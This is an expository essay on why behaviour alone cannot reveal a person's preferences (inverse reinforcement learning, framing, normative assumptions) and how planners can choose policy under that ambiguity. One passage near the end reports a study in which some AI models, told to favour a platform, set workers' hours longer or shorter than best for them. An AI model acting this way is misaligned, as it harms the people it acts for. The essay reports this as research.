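Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove the general result for inverse reinforcement learning. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all her biases. They assume the observer already knows her policy π, meaning what she would do in every situation. If situations include frames, he knows what she would do under every frame, so further observation can't teach him anything.

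Their first theorem is that for every R and every π there is a planner with

p(R) = π.

A planner that ignores the rewards and always produces the observed policy π is consistent with every reward function, so observing π rules none of them out. The usual ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning are milder, because observing a person who plans perfectly in new environments reveals more about her rewards. Here, changing the environment doesn't help, because the planner may respond to the change in any way.

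Take the gym member who buys a membership and then goes home. Beside the sensible explanation, that she wants the benefits of exercise but lacks self-control, Armstrong and Mindermann's argument allows these:

- She cares about nothing, and buying a membership and going home is simply what she does.
- Buying and going home are each rewarding in themselves, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
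- Buying and going home are each unpleasant in themselves, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

If a person's choices reverse with the frame, the last two explanations work only if the rewards change with it, which the definition of a frame rules out. The first explanation still fits the choices, and so does a version of the sensible one in which every reward has the opposite sign and the planner aims for the lowest reward instead of the highest.

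### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and this often works. It lets them dismiss, for example, a theory that gravity will reverse next Tuesday without having to refute it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity is not enough to identify a reward function from choices. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both.

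The shortest program for a planner and reward function that fit the person's behaviour also gives us her policy, because we can run the planner on the reward function. A few more lines turn that policy into any of the three strange explanations, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 to everything else. So each strange explanation is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation. This assumes a reasonable programming language. One could design a language that expresses the sensible explanation in a single character, but choosing that language would amount to choosing the answer.

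The mirror image of the sensible explanation is also about as short, since changing the signs takes very little code. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether she wants something or wants to avoid it.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the shortest one. It has to specify how strong each bias is and explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number seems to change what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A buyer's behaviour alone doesn't reveal which part of their willingness to pay is bias. People's judgements about this also vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions.

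I find this half of their case weaker, and they offer it as an informal argument rather than a proof. A complicated explanation can still be the shortest one that produces everything a person does, just as complicated laws of physics may be the simplest account of what physicists observe. But even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, its mirror image would be only slightly longer, and a slight difference in length is poor evidence about what somebody wants.

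Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Penalising programs that take a long time to run does not help, because a program that merely reproduces her behaviour runs about as fast as the behaviour can be computed. Requiring a simple reward function or a simple planner does not help either, because the simplest reward function is zero everywhere, and "take the action with the highest immediate reward" is a very simple planner.

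### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that people's preferences are unknowable. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. If people can't derive these judgements from behaviour alone, they must share some assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as an error, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. An analyst makes one by assuming that errors swap only neighbouring options in a voter's true ranking and using that to infer what the voter really prefers.

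It is an open question how many such assumptions a machine would need. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility. In the optimistic one, programmers label a few examples, such as a case of anchoring labelled as a bias, and the program then understands the distinction well enough to learn the rest from psychology papers and fiction. In the pessimistic one, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, since somebody will pay more for a chocolate after hearing a high number, and also after smelling the chocolate. A program that sorted the labelled cases correctly could fail on the next one, and greater intelligence wouldn't help if the examples didn't determine the line between biases and preferences.

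Pooling data from many people doesn't remove the need for an assumption. Armstrong points out that the impossibility result applies to the behaviour of all humans together, even if we add everything they have written, because a program can treat the writing as more behaviour. If everybody has the same biases, we could change the sign of everyone's rewards, replace the shared planner with its mirror image, and predict the same behaviour from each person.

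Shared biases are useful once other information has settled which explanation of some people's choices is correct. An analyst who knows how a frame distorts those people's choices, and assumes that it distorts other people's choices in the same way, can infer what the others want.

One way to start is to watch people in tasks where the rewards are known. Researchers can use such tasks to fit a model of behaviour, as Milliken and Hollinger did when they estimated people's driving skill on the assumption that drivers don't want to hit obstacles. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and also uses tasks with known rewards, but it proposes training a program to infer rewards directly from behaviour.

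Suppose a woman using a shopping app takes an €8 gift voucher over a €10 one when the €8 voucher is listed first, but doesn't take a €6 voucher over the €10 one when the €6 voucher is listed first. First place is then worth between €2 and €4 to her. She next chooses between two jackets of unknown value. If she takes whichever is listed first, their values to her differ by at most €4. If she takes jacket x even when jacket y is listed first, x is worth at least €2 more to her. New frames are informative again because her voucher choices have restricted the distortion function.

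This assumes that she prefers more money to less, which few would dispute, and that putting an option first sways her equally for vouchers and jackets, which is much less certain. Bernheim and colleagues had the same difficulty with their riskless tasks, which many people mistook for gambles.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates a person's biases using a specified mechanism for how they affect her attention. In its model, she plans with a simplified picture of her situation, and her biases affect what the picture includes. For each candidate set of biases, a program takes every possible picture, multiplies the chance that she would form it by the chance that she would then act as she did, and adds up the results. It selects the biases that make her actions most likely. This should work in principle with an accurate model and enough data, but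 how much data it takes in practice is less clear. The calculation varies only her biases, so her goal has to be supplied separately.

### Looking beyond the choice

The assumptions could also be about other kinds of evidence. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone may skip the gym and still approve of going. If her preferences are the same when she acts and when she approves, any difference between what she does and what she approves of must come from bias.

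But the difference between action and approval doesn't show which is biased. Martin expects approval to be less biased than action, or at least biased differently, and accepts that a program would still need some labelled examples. The gym member's approval might only reflect what she thinks she ought to say, in which case acting and approving are like two frames that disagree.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider looking inside the decision process. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that he holds the winning pair. The two reward functions are exact opposites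 in this situation, and both explain her call.

If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could distinguish the two versions of her. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. An observer might also find out which version she is by showing her Bob's cards and watching what she does, but he would have to assume that she pursues what she wants at least when she knows the cards.

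Reading the code also requires the observer to assume that a variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that chance. A human brain has no labels, so he would first have to establish which activity represents Alice's estimate of her chances and which represents what she hopes will happen.

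## How should one act when only a set of reward functions is known?

An observer who could read Alice's code might learn whether she wants to win the hand. Employers and governments usually have to act before they know that much about anybody, so they must choose one policy knowing only a set of possible reward functions.

Researchers often assume enough to reach a single answer, a habit Manski calls "incredible certitude". In *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, he and Eytan Sheshinski argue that economists who study people's mistakes should treat policy as a choice under uncertainty. Because the same choices fit many combinations of wishes and mistakes, Manski and Sheshinski want economists to stop claiming they can find the best paternalistic policy, and to assume that the planner's rationality is limited too.

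### Rules for choosing from a set

Suppose the person in the three-option example has one of two reward functions, with values for a, b and c in that order:

u1 = (2, 1, 0) and u2 = (1, 0, 2).

A planner must give her one of the three options. He can discard b at once, because a is better under both reward functions. To choose between a and c he needs a further rule, and there are three common ones:

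- Maximin picks the option with the highest worst-case value.
- Minimax regret looks at how far each option falls short of the best option under the same reward function. It picks the option whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest.
- Averaging assigns a probability to each reward function and picks the option with the highest average value.

| Option | u1 | u2 | Worst value | Largest regret | Average, equal probabilities |
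|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| c | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

All three rules pick a, although averaging would pick c if the probability of u1 were below one third. A planner who can randomise may prefer to give her a with probability two thirds and c otherwise. Her expected reward is then 4/3 under either reward function, and the largest expected regret falls to 2/3.

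Minimax regret can make the planner himself inconsistent. Adding an option d that is worth −2 under u1 and 4 under u2 makes the largest regret 3 for a, 2 for c and 4 for d. He therefore switches from a to c because of an option he doesn't take. The shopper did the same when the shop added a third laptop.

### Sizes and levels that choices don't reveal

Multiplying u2 by 10 or subtracting 10 from it doesn't affect what she would choose under either frame, even among gambles, but either change affects what the planner does.

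| Second reward function | Maximin | Minimax regret | Average, equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 2) | a | a | a |
| (10, 0, 20) | a | c | c |
| (−9, −10, −8) | c | a | a |

After the multiplication, her maximum regret is 10 with a and only 2 with c, so minimax regret picks c. After the subtraction, her worst case is −9 with a and −8 with c, so maximin picks c. To use minimax regret or averaging, we must know whether a difference under one reward function is larger than a difference under the other. To use maximin, we must know under which reward function she is worse off. We can't learn either from her choices under the two frames. Only the rejection of b holds under all such multiplications and subtractions.

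A planner could adopt a convention, such as always setting the best option on the menu to 1 and the worst to 0. This would undo both changes and lead back to a. But the planner would then be assuming that the gap between best and worst matters equally under both reward functions, and adding an option to the menu can change the scale.

### One person treated as several

Economists face the same difficulty when a policy affects several people. If u1 belonged to Ann and u2 to Ben, their choices would not show whether Ben gains more from c than Ann loses. Naik and Reck propose treating one person's frames the way economists treat different people.

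The assumptions are that one of the frames reveals the person's true ranking, that she follows a single ranking within each frame, and that there is some good, such as money, that she wants more of under every frame. The planner's ranking must include all the options, must not change abruptly when an option changes very slightly, and must match every comparison on which all the frames agree.

It follows that his judgement of an option can depend only on how good the option is under each frame. Suppose she is indifferent between x and y under every frame, but he prefers x for some other reason, perhaps because it is traditional. A tiny sum of money added to y would make her prefer y under every frame. If the sum were small enough, he would still prefer x, and so would overrule a preference that she holds under all the frames. Naik and Reck adapted this argument from Kaplow and Shavell, who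 used it for policies that affect many people.

This result doesn't tell the planner how to trade one frame against another. If he can give each frame a probability of being right, and he accepts the usual conditions of expected utility theory, he should average. If he finds several sets of probabilities plausible and prefers to hedge, he should work out the average under each set and judge an option by the lowest:

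value of x = min over plausible probabilities of Σ probability × u(x).

For instance, if the probability of the original u1 lies between 0.2 and 0.6, option a is worth at least 1.2 and c at least 0.8, so he picks a. If the probability lies between 0.1 and 0.3, a is worth at least 1.1 and c at least 1.4, so he picks c. This rule is the same as averaging if he considers only one set of probabilities plausible, and the same as maximin if he considers every set plausible.

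Naik and Reck's theorems show that a planner who satisfies their conditions must be using some scale that makes the frames comparable, but they don't show which scale is right. One candidate is money, where the planner measures each option by the sum that would be equally good for the chooser, starting from some baseline. This makes the frames comparable if the chooser is equally well off under all of them at the baseline and an extra euro there is worth the same under all of them. Defaults provide a plausible baseline, because someone whose favourite option is already the default has no form to fill in and so is equally well off under every frame. The method can fail for an addict who would spend any extra money on the drug, since more money might then make her worse off.

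Sometimes the comparison between frames gives a clear answer. Take the person who can have 100 units of benefit on Friday or 110 on Saturday, and who on any day counts benefits on other days at 80 percent:

| Day of judgement | 100 on Friday | 110 on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 80 | 88 |
| Friday | 100 | 88 |
| Saturday | 80 | 110 |

If Friday and Saturday get equal weight, their totals are 180 for the earlier benefit and 198 for the later one. Thursday's judgement also favours the later benefit, so that benefit is better whatever weight Thursday gets. The extra importance she attaches to the present cancels out because each day gets it once. Naik and Reck prove this for their model of present bias, provided the bias is equally strong in every period. But the last row requires her to care on Saturday about a benefit already in the past, which they admit is "philosophically confusing".

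### A cautious tax on sweet drinks

The problem of levels can affect policy. Suppose a woman acts as if each sweet drink, up to ten a week, gave her €1 more satisfaction than she would recognise on reflection. The planner thinks the probability that this extra satisfaction is real is between 20 and 60 percent. If he settled on 40 percent, he would tax each drink at 60 cents, the expected harm from one more drink.

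Naik and Reck show that a cautious planner should instead use whichever plausible probability makes her welfare lowest. If the satisfaction is an added pleasure, she is worse off when it isn't real. The planner therefore uses 20 percent and sets the tax at 80 cents.

But her behaviour would be the same if she had a craving that was as bad for her as losing €10 a week and each drink relieved €1 of it. She would then be worse off if the craving were real, so the planner would use 60 percent and set the tax at 40 cents. The two descriptions differ only by a constant €10, which has no effect on what she buys. To set the cautious tax, the planner has to know whether the drinks add pleasure or relieve discomfort.

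### Should an employer force people to choose?

The bounds on what employees want in the pension data don't settle what the employer should do about those whom the default sways. *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) studies this decision. In its model, people act as if leaving the default reduced their welfare by γ, but the actual reduction is πγ, where π is the share of γ that is real. If the paperwork is as burdensome as an employee thinks, π is 1. If she never thought about leaving, π is 0, and if she exaggerates the effort because she is procrastinating, π is in between. The employer can infer γ from employees' choices, but not π.

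In the earlier inertia example, γ is 5 for both employees. One would gain 3 units from joining the plan and the other would lose 3. If nobody is enrolled by default, both stay out. If the firm makes them choose, the first employee gains 3 and each bears a real cost of 5π, so the total change is 3 − 10π. Forcing a choice is therefore better than this default only if π is below 0.3. Goldin and Reck prove that, unless everyone wants the same option, forcing people to choose is the best policy when π is low enough and the worst when it is high enough. When π is high and preferences are spread evenly around a common middle, the best policy is the default that the fewest people leave.

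They applied the model to a firm with a 401(k) plan, the usual American workplace pension, where the employer matched half of contributions up to 6 percent of pay. Employees behaved as if leaving the default cost them 5.07 percent of their salary on average, or $2,028 at the median salary of $40,000. If the firm can only set a default contribution, 6 percent is best whatever π is. If it can also force employees to choose, the best policy depends on whether π is above or below 8 percent, which corresponds to a cost of about $160 for the median employee.

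That threshold is low, but $160 is still a lot for filling in a form, so forcing a choice could well be right. The case for it is weaker if people who choose for themselves save too little. Forcing a choice helps most if employees exaggerate the trouble of leaving the default but choose well once they leave it. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Rationalizations and mistakes*, find the same ambiguity in health insurance and social benefits. For example, someone who stays in an old health plan may be avoiding a real burden or making a mistake.

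Naik and Reck add caution to the model. If the planner's best guess about π favours forcing a choice, a little doubt about that guess doesn't change the policy. With enough doubt, he should instead set the default at the option he expects to be best for people, because forcing a choice makes them much worse off if the effort of choosing turns out to be real.

### Mandates and free choice

A planner can also take the choice away. Manski and Sheshinski give the example of a minimum age for drawing a pension, which stops short-sighted people from retiring too soon but hurts those who have good reason to stop early, such as poor health. They show that the loss from free choice depends on how often people choose wrongly multiplied by how much they lose when they do, so a planner who knows only how often people make mistakes can't work out the loss. For example, if 30 percent of people make a mistake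 that costs €10, the average loss is €3, but if 2 percent make a mistake that costs €1,000, it is €20.

They also recall an earlier result of Manski's about two treatments that either work or fail. Suppose treatment A would work for 60 percent of patients and treatment B for 50 percent, but nobody knows how well patients choose between them. The share cured could be anywhere from 10 percent, if patients always chose wrongly, to 100 percent, if they always chose the treatment that works for them. Making A compulsory would cure 60 percent for certain.

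Both cautious rules, maximin and minimax regret, favour compulsion here. In the worst case, compulsion cures 60 percent of patients and free choice cures 10 percent. The largest regret is 40 points for compulsion and 50 for free choice. But the 10 percent figure assumes that people reliably choose what is bad for them. If we assume instead that patients for whom only one treatment works choose it at least half the time, free choice cures at least 55 percent. The largest regret for free choice is then 5 points, so minimax regret favours free choice, while maximin still favours compulsion by 60 percent to 55.

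### Asking and deferring

A program that acts for a person can ask her a question first or leave the choice to her. With the original u1 and u2 and equal probabilities, a program that acts at once does best by choosing a, which is worth 1.5 on average. If it first learned which reward function was right, it could always get 2. A question that revealed the right reward function would be worth up to 0.5.

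But asking her to choose between a and c again would not settle it. She would answer a under frame 1 and c under frame 2, which is already known. A useful question would have to provide evidence about which frame misleads her. Deferring to her has the same weakness, because her choice would still depend on the frame, and a program that controls how the options appear would in effect make the choice for her.

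In inverse reinforcement learning, behaviour doesn't determine the scale of the rewards, so the regret from a wrong decision has no upper limit. A program that minimises its largest possible regret must first limit the size of the rewards, and the choice of limit affects which errors it avoids.

### When an AI agent has made the choice

When programs choose for people, an analyst who observes the results learns even less about what people want. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, study workers whose hours are set by an AI agent under a rule that the government can't see. A worker who sets her own hours loses almost nothing from a slight change in them, because she has already chosen the hours that suit her best. If an agent makes her work too much, a tax that reduces her hours also helps her directly, but if it gives her too little work, the tax does additional harm. They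 prove that the two cases can produce the same incomes and responses to taxes.

They write the welfare effect of a small tax rise as

A − (t + χ) × B ÷ (1 − t),

where t is the tax rate, A is the value of the transfer if nobody's income changed, and B measures how strongly incomes respond. χ is the welfare effect of working to earn slightly more, averaged across workers with more weight on those who respond more, and it is negative when agents overwork people. Suppose t = 0.4, A = 0.25 and B = 0.3, and the government knows only that χ lies between −0.3 and 0.2. The effect is then between −0.05 and 0.20, so the tax rise could do harm. If audits showed that χ can't be positive, the effect would be at least 0.05. The government could then raise the tax without knowing χ exactly.

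Knowing the agent's instructions may not be enough to determine the sign of χ. Zhang and colleagues gave five AI models tables of working hours with a score for each option. Models told to act as a faithful assistant chose the highest-scoring option in all 450 runs. When the instructions also favoured completed work for a platform, GPT-mini chose longer hours than the best-scoring ones in 196 of 720 runs and shorter ones in 11. GLM chose longer hours in 20 runs and shorter ones in 65, and Claude chose the best-scoring hours in 711. The same instruction can therefore push different models in opposite directions, although these were answers to prompts and involved no real workers.

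### Does caution protect the status quo?

One objection to cautious rules is that they favour the status quo. This is true of a planner who makes a change only if every reward function in the set ranks it as an improvement. With the original u1 and u2, he would move the person if she started at b but leave her where she was if she started at a or c, although he knows the same things about her in each case.

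Maximin has no such bias when the levels are given independently, since it picks a wherever she starts. But the bias returns if the planner measures each option as a gain or loss from the status quo. If she has c now, u2 becomes (−1, −2, 0), the worst case for a is a loss of 1, and maximin keeps her at c. Setting every reward function to zero at the status quo assumes that she is equally well off today whichever one is right. Minimax regret avoids this problem because it uses only differences between options.

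Caution can also favour intervention, as it did with the 80-cent tax and the compulsory treatment. Even a planner who insists on complete agreement sometimes has to intervene. If the firm with the 401(k) plan enrolled nobody by default, he would raise the default contribution to 6 percent, because that default is best no matter how much of the cost of opting out is real.
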